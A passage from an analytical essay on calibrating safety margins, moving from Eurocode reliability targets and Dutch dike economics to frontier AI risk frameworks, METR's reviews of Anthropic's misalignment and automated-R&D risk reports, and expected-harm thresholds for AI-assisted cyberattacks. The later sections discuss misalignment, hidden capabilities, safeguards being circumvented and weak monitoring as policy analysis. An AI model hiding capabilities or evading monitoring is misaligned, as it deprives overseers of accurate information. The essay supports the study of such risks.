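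Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, doubt that any increase is necessary. Designers take their wind and snow loads from national maps, and in several countries the maps show higher loads than the data justify. Existing designs meet the target when the calculation includes this hidden margin. Leaving it out makes the factors appear too low, and raising them would waste material. This is a good reason for caution about the figure of 2.35 for snow. It also means that a country that corrected its maps but left its factors alone would make new buildings less safe.

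The studies disagree on whether average reliability is too low. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) finds that average values are generally above the target, though a significant share of designs fall short. The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about loads and strengths, since the average is very sensitive to them. The wide scatter is a more robust finding. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, compared countries' versions of the codes and found reliability values from 2.9 for a composite slab to 6.8 for a masonry wall.

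Some individual factors look wrong by any of these standards. Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, found that the factor for concrete in the earlier Eurocode was about 20% too low for shear. The new code has a different shear formula with its own factor, the 1.40 derived above.

All these studies responded to calculations rather than collapses. Köhler and colleagues note that countries had used the Eurocodes for roughly 20 years, under each of the three rules, without reports of higher failure rates. An engineer who trusts long use would say that the calculated shortfall probably comes from the model. That may well be true of the average, but it's less convincing for the designs at 2.4, because a few extra failures among an uncommon type of structure could easily go unnoticed.

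### Notional probabilities

Engineers call these failure probabilities notional, meaning they are useful for comparing designs but don't predict how many structures will fail. One reason is that the calculations leave out human error. If mistakes in design or construction caused ten buildings in a million to collapse each year, raising β from 4.7 to 5.2 would reduce total collapses only from about 11.3 in a million to 10.1.

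In these calculations, "failure" means that one member reaches a limit, such as the load at which it begins to yield. The rest of the building may hold that member up, so the 1 in 25 chance of failure for earthquakes in the American study doesn't mean that one building in 25 will collapse.

The calculated β also depends on the method used. Feiri and colleagues calculated it in four ways for one strength formula with three uncertain inputs and a partial factor of 1.60. The simple method in the new Eurocode for concrete gave 4.29, and an older Eurocode method gave 4.18. Two more advanced methods gave 3.66 and 3.57, the latter by simulation. The highest and lowest values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 110,000 and 1 in 5,600. Because the simple method gave the most favourable result, using it to justify a smaller factor could lead to an unsafe design.

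Calibration can work on a notional scale as long as everyone uses the same one. If a method overstates β by 0.7 for both old and new designs, matching them still works. Mixing scales is dangerous, for instance calculating the target with one method and checking new designs with another that gives higher values of β.

### What survival can show

The inference from 100,000 structures standing for 30 years assumed that failures are independent. Failures from snow and wind aren't, because one storm loads every roof in a region. If all the structures are in the same region, they have been through only 30 winters between them. Thirty winters without a disaster are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of disaster as high as 1 in 10. Long use is strong evidence about loads that vary from building to building, such as furniture, but much weaker evidence about rare events that strike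 many buildings together. Yet the American team used the absence of problems to justify lower targets for wind and earthquakes, where the evidence was weakest.

Survival is also evidence only about structures similar to the survivors. Matching a new design's β to that of old designs cancels an error when it affects both equally. Suppose a committee believes that the snow load on a roof has a standard deviation of 5, but it is really 10. The committee requires a calculated β of 4.7 for both heavy roofs, whose own weight has a standard deviation of 10, and light roofs, whose weight has a standard deviation of 2. The true β is 3.7 for the heavy roofs, which means a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. For the light roofs it is 2.5, which means about 1 in 150. Engineers with decades of experience with heavy roofs would have little warning that light ones fail so much more often.

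According to NIST, safety factors based on experience work well while a technology is stable or changes slowly, because the people writing the standards have time to learn. New materials may not give them that time. JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) gives special attention to glass, fibre-reinforced polymers and membrane structures, all new to the second generation of the codes. A committee can give a glass beam the same target β as a steel one, but steel's long record doesn't show that the calculation for glass is right.

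Software changes much faster than building materials. Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic signals worked well in small power cuts but added to congestion in San Francisco's large one. The small power cuts provided real evidence, but few cars had needed help at once. A developer who requires each new version to be as safe as the last has the same problem if the fleet grows or moves to a new city between versions.

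Even a perfect record can't show that a margin was larger than necessary. If 10,000 independent structures each have a 50-year β of 3, about 13 will fail within 50 years. The chance that none will fail is 73% if β is 4 and 99.7% if it is 5. A record without failures is therefore good evidence against β = 3 but hardly distinguishes 4 from 5, although a β of 5 may need considerably more steel. When the next code is calibrated to existing designs, it keeps any excess margin, and a few more decades without failures then seem to support it.

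Averaging removes some of this excess margin without showing that it was unnecessary. If a committee brings all its designs to a common β of 3, those that used to have a β of 5 become weaker than any design of their kind in the record. The American team let each material group choose its own target so that no group had to accept such a reduction, and their worked examples for masonry walls used values from 5 to 7.5. Whether a brick wall needs a β of 7.4 depends on what the extra bricks cost and what losses they prevent, and a record of walls that stayed up includes neither figure.

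## Choosing the margin by what it costs and what it saves

People who choose margins by costs and consequences start from the premise that every margin uses resources that might have prevented more harm elsewhere. The money spent on a brick wall with a β of 7.4, for example, could have strengthened something weaker. Suppose a city owns two systems, each facing the usual yearly load with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. One has a capacity of 190, the other 150, and a failure of either would do the same damage. Moving one unit of capacity from the stronger system to the weaker raises the stronger one's yearly chance of failure by about 0.9 in a million and cuts the weaker one's by about 820 in a million. The city can expect fewer failures without spending more. A committee that calibrates to existing practice might leave both margins alone, because neither system has failed.

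Caution can also shift harm elsewhere. If a driverless taxi service pauses in heavy rain and its riders drive themselves home, the pause may prevent fewer injuries than the company would estimate from its own records.

### The marginal-cost rule

Let each unit of capacity cost u a year, and let a failure cost F however far the load exceeds the capacity c. The expected yearly total is

u × c + F × P(load > c)

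One more unit of capacity costs u. It prevents a failure only in years when the load falls between c and c + 1, so it saves about F × f(c), where f is the probability density of the load. The developer should keep adding capacity until the saving has fallen to the cost:

f(c) = u / F

In the earlier version of this example, each unit of overload cost 200, so the best capacity depended on the probability of exceeding it. Here any overload causes the full damage, as when a dike breaks, so the best capacity depends on the probability density of the load at that capacity.

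If a failure costs 10,000 times as much as a unit of capacity, the best capacity is where the density falls to 1 in 10,000. This is about 165, or 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the yearly chance of failure there is about 1 in 1,800. If a failure costs ten times that, the best capacity is about 178 and the yearly chance of failure is about 1 in 21,000. A tenfold disagreement about the cost of a failure therefore changes the best capacity by only 8%.

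A developer who is unsure which damage figure is right should lean towards the higher one. Building 165 when the higher figure is right costs an average of 39 units a year more than necessary, while building 178 when the lower figure is right costs only 8 more.

### Thin and heavy tails

These results depend on the thin tail of the normal distribution. Suppose instead that the chance of exceeding a load x falls as 1/x², a power law with exponent 2. The density then falls as 1/x³, so reducing the density tenfold requires multiplying the capacity by the cube root of 10, about 2.15. The table scales the power law so that both tails give 165 in the first row.

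| Cost of failure, in units of capacity per year | Best capacity, normal tail | Best capacity, power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 165 | 165 |
| 100,000 | 178 | 356 |
| 1,000,000 | 189 | 766 |

If a failure costs 100,000 and the tail follows the power law, a developer who assumes a normal tail builds 178 and pays about 355 a year more than necessary. That is nine times the extra cost of underestimating the damage tenfold when the tail is normal. The shape of the tail can matter more than the exact cost of failure, and it is harder to learn from a short record.

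### Dutch dikes

The best-known use of the rule followed the North Sea flood of February 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Dutch engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. The government's Delta Commission wanted a better method, and van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, supplied one. High tides at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 closely followed an exponential tail, in which each extra metre divides the chance of exceeding a level by the same factor. In the simplest version, the best number of metres to add is

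X = (1/α) × ln( p₀ V α / (r u) )

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of exceeding the present height, V is the value a flood would destroy, u is the cost of each metre, r is the interest rate and α is how fast the tail falls. The formula includes the interest rate because the country pays for a dike once but benefits for many years. With van Dantzig's cautious α of 2.6 per metre, a tenfold rise in V adds about 0.89 metres, whatever the starting height.

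Economists later corrected the method. *Optimal safety standards dike ring areas*, a study from the Dutch planning bureau CPB, calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" because it sets the same probability of water exceeding the dike after each investment. The key variable should be the expected yearly loss, because a flood of the same probability does more damage as a country grows richer.

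Kind, in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, applied an updated model to the whole country. The results below are for 2050.

| Area | Flood damage | Cost of a tenfold cut in flood probability | Best yearly flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 1 in 13,700 |
| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 8,700 |
| Betuwe | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 1 in 2,700 |

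Zutphen warrants more protection than the Betuwe, despite having less than a tenth as much to lose, because protecting it is much cheaper. Kind found that, across all areas, the best standard, in years per flood, is roughly 38 times the ratio of damage to cost. The marginal-cost rule explains this relationship, since with an exponential tail and the government's discount rate of 5.5% it gives a multiplier of ln(10)/0.055, or about 42.

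Legal standards looked too low along the Rhine and Meuse and relatively high in the north and south-west. In 2008 a government committee had recommended making every area's standard at least ten times stricter, but it had not compared costs and benefits, and Kind's analysis did not support the recommendation.

### Targets for buildings

Köhler derives a similar rule for structures. The designer adds strength until the fall in failure probability from the last addition, multiplied by the cost of failure, only just covers the yearly cost of that addition. The best strength therefore depends on how quickly the failure probability falls as strength is added, not on how high it is. If construction mistakes bring down ten buildings in a million however thick the beams are, the best thickness stays the same. The calculation can therefore lead to a good design even when its failure probability is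 far too low.

The international Joint Committee on Structural Safety derived its reliability targets from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures. Its *Target Reliability* gives these one-year values of β, with approximate failure probabilities.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
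| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1 million) |

The consequence class depends on the cost of construction plus the cost of failure, divided by the cost of construction. Consequences are minor when this ratio is below 2, moderate from 2 to 5 (offices and flats, for example) and large from 5 to 10 (hospitals and major bridges). Above 10, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may conclude that the structure should not be built.

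The middle case is the most common, with β = 4.2. The Eurocodes' figure of 4.7 for ordinary buildings appears only where consequences are large and adding safety costs little, and Köhler could find no documentation of how that figure was chosen.

JCSS also recommends a *lower* target when the load or strength is very uncertain, with a standard deviation above 40% of the mean. A lower β need not mean a weaker structure. If the yearly load's standard deviation rises from 20 to 50 and a failure still costs 10,000, the best capacity rises from 165 to 248 while β falls from 3.25 to 2.96. Raising β by a given amount now takes more capacity, so the developer stops at a lower β. JCSS mentions earthquakes as a typical case, which gives an economic reason for low earthquake targets like those the American team adopted in 1980.

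### Putting a figure on lives

The cost of failure has to include deaths. Van Dantzig noted that governments spend very different amounts to save a life, depending on how much a danger captures the public imagination, so average past spending is a poor guide. He provisionally doubled the material loss to account for deaths. Under the formula above, doubling V adds about 27 centimetres to a dike's height.

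Modern studies usually measure what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. In Kind's example, someone who would pay €9 a year to cut their yearly chance of dying in a flood from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million values a statistical life at €1 million. Surveys of Dutch households produced values of about €7 million for a statistical life, €100,000 for a serious injury and €2,500 for the distress of an evacuation. These and other intangible losses made up about 30% of the total damage.

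Köhler describes another method, the Life Quality Index, which estimates what a national economy can afford to spend on saving a life. At a 3% interest rate, and adjusted for purchasing power, it gives about $2.8 million in the United States and $48,000 in Mali. Engineers use such figures to set a *minimum* level of safety, and the economic optimum may be higher. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $100 a year and a failure kills one person. With the American figure, the minimum capacity for the yearly load is about 171 and the chance of failure is about 1 in 5,400. With the Malian figure, the minimum is about 143 and the chance is about 1 in 60. Köhler stresses that the figures reflect a society's ability to pay, not the worth of a person. That is fair, but people in Mali would still live with much weaker buildings.

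Governments can also decide not to count health benefits at all. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, January 2026) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets pollution limits. If the agency still counts what the limits cost industry, the comparison will favour weaker limits.

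### Robust satisficing

A developer who can't put a price on failure may still know what loss would be acceptable, and robust satisficing requires only that figure. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, set out the general framework. With τ as the acceptable loss and W as the Wasserstein distance, the problem is

minimize k over x and k ≥ 0, such that E_Q[loss(x)] ≤ τ + k × W(Q, P̂) for every distribution Q

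The number k, the decision's fragility, limits how fast the expected loss can rise above τ. This limit applies to every distribution, however distant, so there is no radius to set. A larger τ gives up more performance in expected conditions but usually allows a lower fragility.

For a developer who pays 1 for each unit of capacity and 200 for each unit of overload, and knows that the load can never exceed 300, the lowest expected cost is about 158 a year, at a capacity of 151.5. If the developer will accept an expected cost of 180, robust satisficing gives a capacity of about 175 and reduces the fragility from 200 to 169. Accepting 200 gives a capacity of about 196 and a fragility of 141. As the radius grew in the same problem, the chosen capacity jumped from 151.5 straight to 300, whereas stating a budget makes the capacities in between available. Without a ceiling on the load, however,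 the fragility is 200 at every capacity, so the method gives no basis for choosing one capacity over another.

Long, Sim and Zhou reported better results on new data in portfolio and inventory problems. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) provided the first statistical guarantees, but its bound could only get worse as τ rose, so it could not show what the sacrifice bought. Li and colleagues derived one that does:

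excess loss ≤ k × (distance from the old distribution to P_new) + (τ − lowest loss on the data) + terms that do not depend on τ

If the developer knows the size of the shift and sets the radius equal to it, the distance term in the earlier bound disappears. Satisficing only reduces the coefficient on distance to k, so the radius gives the better bound.

Now suppose that the developer knows the direction of the shift and has to guess its size. Satisficing has the better bound if

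guessed distance / true distance ≤ 1 − k/L

where L is again the limit on how steep the loss can be. If k is 60% of L, the guess has to be at most 40% of the true distance. With a guess that is correct or too high, the bounds don't settle which method is better. The radius covers the shift, but the developer also pays for protection in every other direction.

Their simulations mostly agree. In one, a seller stocked two products, and running short of the second was more expensive. When only the size of the shift was known, the radius generally did better than satisficing over 500 random directions, and satisficing did worse overall than using no protection. When the direction was known, satisficing could win if the developer badly underestimated a rise in demand for the second product. If demand rose mainly for the first, satisficing did much worse as the developer's guess grew, because both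 methods tended to protect the second.

Which method was cheaper also depended on the price of advance orders. In a simulation of ten stores facing higher demand, emergency orders cost 30 a unit. When advance orders cost 5, satisficing was cheaper if the developer greatly underestimated the shift, and using the radius led to heavy overstocking if the developer overestimated it. When advance orders cost 20, using the radius became cheaper if the developer overestimated the shift.

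### The price of more reliability

A developer without a target loss can compare how much several margins reduce performance before choosing one. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) does this for the placement of assets that an adversary might attack. A margin with a radius of 0.4 achieved most of the available gain in robustness and reduced the quality of the placement by 2.1%. Doubling the radius increased that reduction to 10.7%. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) gives a way to plot, with statistical guarantees, the performance lost to caution against the chance that the outcome falls outside the protected set.

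Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, give a formula for the slope of the curve. For problems where uncertainty affects only the objective, and under some regularity conditions,

marginal cost of reliability = fragility / density of past forecast errors at the current threshold

Where past errors are sparse, a small gain in coverage requires a much wider set. If the errors follow the upper tail of a normal distribution and the fragility stays the same, adding a tenth of a percentage point of coverage causes about seven times as much loss at 99.5% coverage as at 95%.

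The developer still needs to know how large the losses would be in the uncovered cases. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) shows that minimizing expected loss requires a penalty for outcomes outside the set whenever they could cause larger losses than those inside it. Two systems with 99% coverage may therefore need very different margins if a miss only delays a passenger in one but leads to a drowning in the other.

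### Unknown probabilities

Critics object that nobody knows the probabilities this approach needs. Van Dantzig admitted that many of his numbers were rough, and checked what would happen if they were all unfavourable. He got a dike height of 6.73 metres with the most pessimistic reasonable values and about 6 metres with several more moderate combinations. The existing dike was 4.25 metres high. Kind's 80% intervals for the best flood probability span a factor of five, which at van Dantzig's α corresponds to about 0.6 metres of dike height, but the ranking of areas remained much the same.

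This is a good reply if the tail has the assumed shape, but a developer can test a range of values for α and still miss a heavier tail. At Hook of Holland, the highest floods tended to lie above the exponential line, and a group of storms that had followed similar paths produced a different line.

Robust satisficing may not avoid the problem either. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses whether the version used in long-term policy analysis is plausible only because people implicitly use probabilities. A planner who prefers a policy that works in 90 of 100 scenarios to one that works in 60 seems to assume that the extra 30 are reasonably likely. The Wasserstein version has a similar weakness, since it applies the same limit to every shift of a given size, whether or not the shift is plausible.

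### Irreversible harm

An average is a natural guide when losses recur and a society can recover from each one. Van Dantzig doubted that there were enough comparable disasters to justify relying on an average, and warned that a flood could be so large that the country would lack the resources to reclaim the land. He suggested multiplying V by a factor to account for deaths and losses on that scale, and wrote that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose the factor.

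How well this works depends on the tail. If the cost of failure rises a thousandfold from 10,000, the best capacity for the normal load rises only from 165 to 199, so a developer can treat failure as a catastrophe with a modest increase in capacity. With the power-law tail, the best capacity rises to about 1,650. If the system needs that much capacity, it may be better not to build it, which JCSS allows for when consequences are extreme. Limits on the expected harm from frontier AI raise the same difficulty.

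Averages also leave out how badly a loss hurts the people who suffer it. Kind added 8% to material damage because households would pay extra to avoid ruin. He assumed that the government would compensate them for 75% of their losses. At 50% compensation, the addition would be 41%.

### People who did not choose the risk

The person who pays for a margin is often not the one in danger. Köhler notes that private owners usually apply a higher interest rate than society should, which makes the yearly cost of strength look larger. Doubling this apparent cost lowers the best capacity for the yearly load only from 165 to 161, but it doubles the chance of failure. He argues that the minimum acceptable safety should always be based on society's rate.

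A total can also hide the fact that a few people bear most of the danger. Dutch flood policy therefore combines cost-benefit analysis with a minimum level of safety for each person. Delta Programme's *Delta Decision* promises that by 2050 nobody behind the dikes will face more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. Places where a flood would cause many deaths or great damage get more protection. The Dutch House of Representatives passed the standards in 2016 (Delta Programme, *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives*, 2016). Meeting the minimum may require money that would save more lives elsewhere, but it protects people in sparsely populated areas however little their property is worth.

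A limit on each person's risk doesn't limit the total number of deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car model whose technical faults cause 0.01 deaths a year when 1,000 of the cars are on the road. With 10 million cars, the same fault rate causes 100 deaths a year, though no individual driver is in greater danger. To keep the total at 0.01, each car would have to be 10,000 times safer.

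## Judging the margin case by case: frontier AI developers

Weighing costs against losses requires at least a rough estimate of how likely a failure is. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, often lack one for the harms they fear most. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It might also pursue aims its developer never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Developers test each model, describe its safeguards and argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than calculating a margin.

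The best reason to judge the margin case by case is that frontier AI developers have almost no comparable cases to work from, and fewer than insurance supervisors, whose record is also short. Even supporters of numerical thresholds concede that comparable cases are lacking for biological weapons. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that successful sophisticated attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can check an estimate of their frequency, success rate or death toll against outcomes.

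The systems also change quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished the attack in ten attempts. Two months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts. A margin calibrated on the February model would have been out of date by April. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to this pace of change.

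In these conditions, a stated probability of 1 in 10,000 could mislead people. It would look like a structural engineer's figure but lack the evidence of decades of standing buildings, and a company could reach it by adjusting inputs that nobody can check. A written argument at least shows which premises its conclusion depends on. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the risk from misaligned models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with an internal review and another by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

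Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". A third is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A critic can dispute each claim separately and see which conclusions depend on it.

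However, verbal likelihoods are hard to combine unless everyone attaches the same numbers to them. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 75%. The chance that the misalignment exists and the mitigation fails is then 0.25%. Another reader could also reasonably take them to mean 5% and 55%, and would get 2.25%, which is nine times as high.

### The EU Code's safety-margin requirement

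European rules allow this kind of judgement. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each main risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They must then include a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

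The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for example if a model becomes more capable after its assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to draw out everything the model could do, a problem known as under-elicitation.
- Safeguards may fail because someone gets around them or switches them off.

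It gives no size, formula or unit for the margin. A unit would be hard to choose because the three allowances measure different things. For example, a developer might allow for a model scoring ten points higher on a test than it has so far, and for one attack in 50 getting past a filter. The developer can't add these together without estimating how each affects harm.

One of the Code's suggestions, to consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments, could lead to a numerical margin. A developer could rank the errors of its past assessments, as in conformal calibration, but it is unlikely to have the 19 comparable cases needed for 95% confidence. The method also requires exchangeable cases, and steadily improving models aren't exchangeable.

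The margin affects whether a company can proceed. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must first add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model as necessary. It must also describe its margins to the EU's AI Office and list the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. A regulator can therefore ask why a company chose a particular margin, even though the Code doesn't set a required width.

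Developers must comply with the Act, but signing the Code is voluntary, and they may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). On the overview's timetable, the European Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to demand access to models or recall them. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In late 2026, the duties therefore have legal force for newer models, while the Code's wording on margins remains a voluntary commitment by the companies that signed it.

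### Margins in developers' own frameworks

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Many of these frameworks define capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A developer can create a margin by acting before it is sure that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but treated the model as if it could. Anthropic made a similar provisional decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

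In this kind of margin, the burden of proof serves the same purpose as a radius. The developer applies the safeguards when it can no longer rule the capability out, so weaker evidence leads to earlier action. This is sensible, but outsiders can't calculate the threshold because it depends on how much evidence the developer requires to rule the capability out.

Some thresholds do contain numbers. Anterola and colleagues compare what three companies had written about AI that speeds up AI research:

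| Company | Threshold for faster AI progress |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Double the expected rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |

Anthropic has since revised its threshold. These numbers mark the danger line, but they don't set how far ahead of it a company should act.

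A numerical threshold also needs an allowance for measurement error. Anthropic tested how much its models helped people write biological protocols, and set a doubling of participants' scores as a warning level in advance. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the true effect of Opus 4.5 could easily have been above 2.

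Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most companies kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development.

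The scores measure written commitments, so a cautious company with a vague document would score badly. They also depend on the evaluators' judgement and their chosen standard, which favours explicit risk tolerances. But vagueness is a problem for the case-by-case approach, because outsiders have to rely on scrutiny instead of a number. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept them. Some of this is avoidable, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

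### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in the pilot. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models.

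If a model is safe because it can't yet do much harm, that margin shrinks with each more capable model, and developers are working hard to make models more capable. Safeguards could in principle improve as quickly, but the reviewers were not relying mainly on them.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If a method would give a low estimate whatever the risk, a low estimate is no reassurance, even when the risk is in fact low. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

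The review therefore supports part of the case for written arguments, because the reviewers could agree with the conclusion while rejecting much of its support. That would have been harder if Anthropic had published only a probability. An earlier exchange shows that criticism can also lead to changes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated AI research, and then published an updated review covering the revisions it expected Anthropic to make.

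The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic did not veto or redact the review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early-warning threshold is itself a safety margin, and it loses its value if nobody can tell whether the models have crossed it.

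METR's wider access did not extend to the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means readers can't check METR's judgment the way anyone can recompute a partial factor in a building code. They have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself says is open to several interpretations.

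### Deriving thresholds from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want companies to share minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit. For deliberate misuse, they start from expected harm. Their calculation for cyberattacks adds up, over ten types of attack,

added harm = extra attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

One example is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The calculation starts from 50,000 attempts a year and assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 5,000. If 60% of the additional attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The added harm from all ten types is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model.

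The calculation compares this with $1 billion, the amount of damage that California's law on frontier AI uses to define a catastrophe. To bring expected harm down to that level, safeguards would have to cut dangerous access to

1 / 67.9 = 1.5%

of what it would be with public access. Ordinary safety filters would leave $39.3 billion of harm under the proposal's assumptions, while restricting the model to vetted customers would leave about $0.3 billion. Unlike the marginal-cost rule, this sets a ceiling on harm without counting what the restrictions cost legitimate users.

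Anterola and colleagues are open about the gaps:

- The total scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to the central estimate of $500 billion.
- Their figures for how much each safeguard reduces access are their own assumptions, with no measurements behind them.
- They count no benefit from defenders using AI, although about 73% of the harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, where they think defences are most mature.
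- The legal figure of $1 billion refers to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small ones.
- Two ways of estimating the success rate for attacks on company networks give 60% and 8.4%.

The calculation also leaves out any improvement in attacks that would have happened anyway. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from the assumed 50% to 60%, that would add $20 billion.

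The proposed threshold requires stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero within a fixed computing budget, regardless of these sums. But the expected harm from models that never complete the attack is still $49.9 billion, so the same arithmetic would require cutting access to them to 2%. For a model that completes it six times out of ten, access would have to be cut to 1.5%. Expected harm therefore gives little reason to set the threshold at the first completion.

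The statistical test has a weakness too. It is meant to keep one lucky run from crossing the threshold, so it requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the chosen interval, one success in ten trials is enough, because it gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. The test can also miss a capable model, since one that completes the attack 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. A cautious developer would therefore need more trials or an earlier trigger.

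Even an imperfect common threshold would have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards that its framework required. Mythos Preview completed it in six, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require any safeguards in response. Anthropic could still take precautions, but outsiders had no commitment to check them against.

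For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues gave up on estimating harm and looked for a threshold consistent with all three companies' wording. They chose progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. By their figures, Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend, well below that threshold. This is more than the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but the policy also requires a year's worth of doubled progress and a plausible link to automation. A common minimum that has to fit every company's existing commitments will tend to be close to the most permissive of them.

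They could not set a threshold for biological weapons because they lacked evidence of how much AI helps with the practical stages of an attack, such as obtaining materials and delivering a weapon. They propose asking panels of experts to estimate this. No record of attacks exists to check the experts' estimates against, so the estimates would still need a written argument to defend them.

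## Can past data show how far conditions will change?

Unlike frontier AI developers, who have almost no record of failures to learn from, most people who set safety margins have some record and must decide how much to trust it. Conformal calibration, validation on held-out data and the insurance stresses all assume that conditions will change about as much as they have before. Critics reply that past variation does not limit future change. Frezal, for example, argued that a 200-year record would describe a different world.

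In the extreme case the critics are right. Li and colleagues note that if a developer knows nothing about a shift beyond the training sample, learning that stays reliable under every possible shift is generally impossible. Clinical trials give a simple illustration. Researchers who can't recruit enough patients for a comparison group sometimes add patients from an earlier trial. Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, work out how far this could distort the result. For an outcome on a continuous scale,

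worst-case bias = w × ρ

where w is the weight on the earlier patients and ρ is the Wasserstein radius, the furthest their distribution may lie from that of the current ones. If the earlier patients get half the weight and ρ is 4 points, the comparison group's average could be wrong by 2 points. If ρ has no limit, the only safe weight is zero.

Anyone who uses past data to set a safety margin assumes some limit on how far conditions will change, even if they haven't written it down. The practical dispute is whether that limit can be estimated from the data.

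### How many past episodes a margin needs

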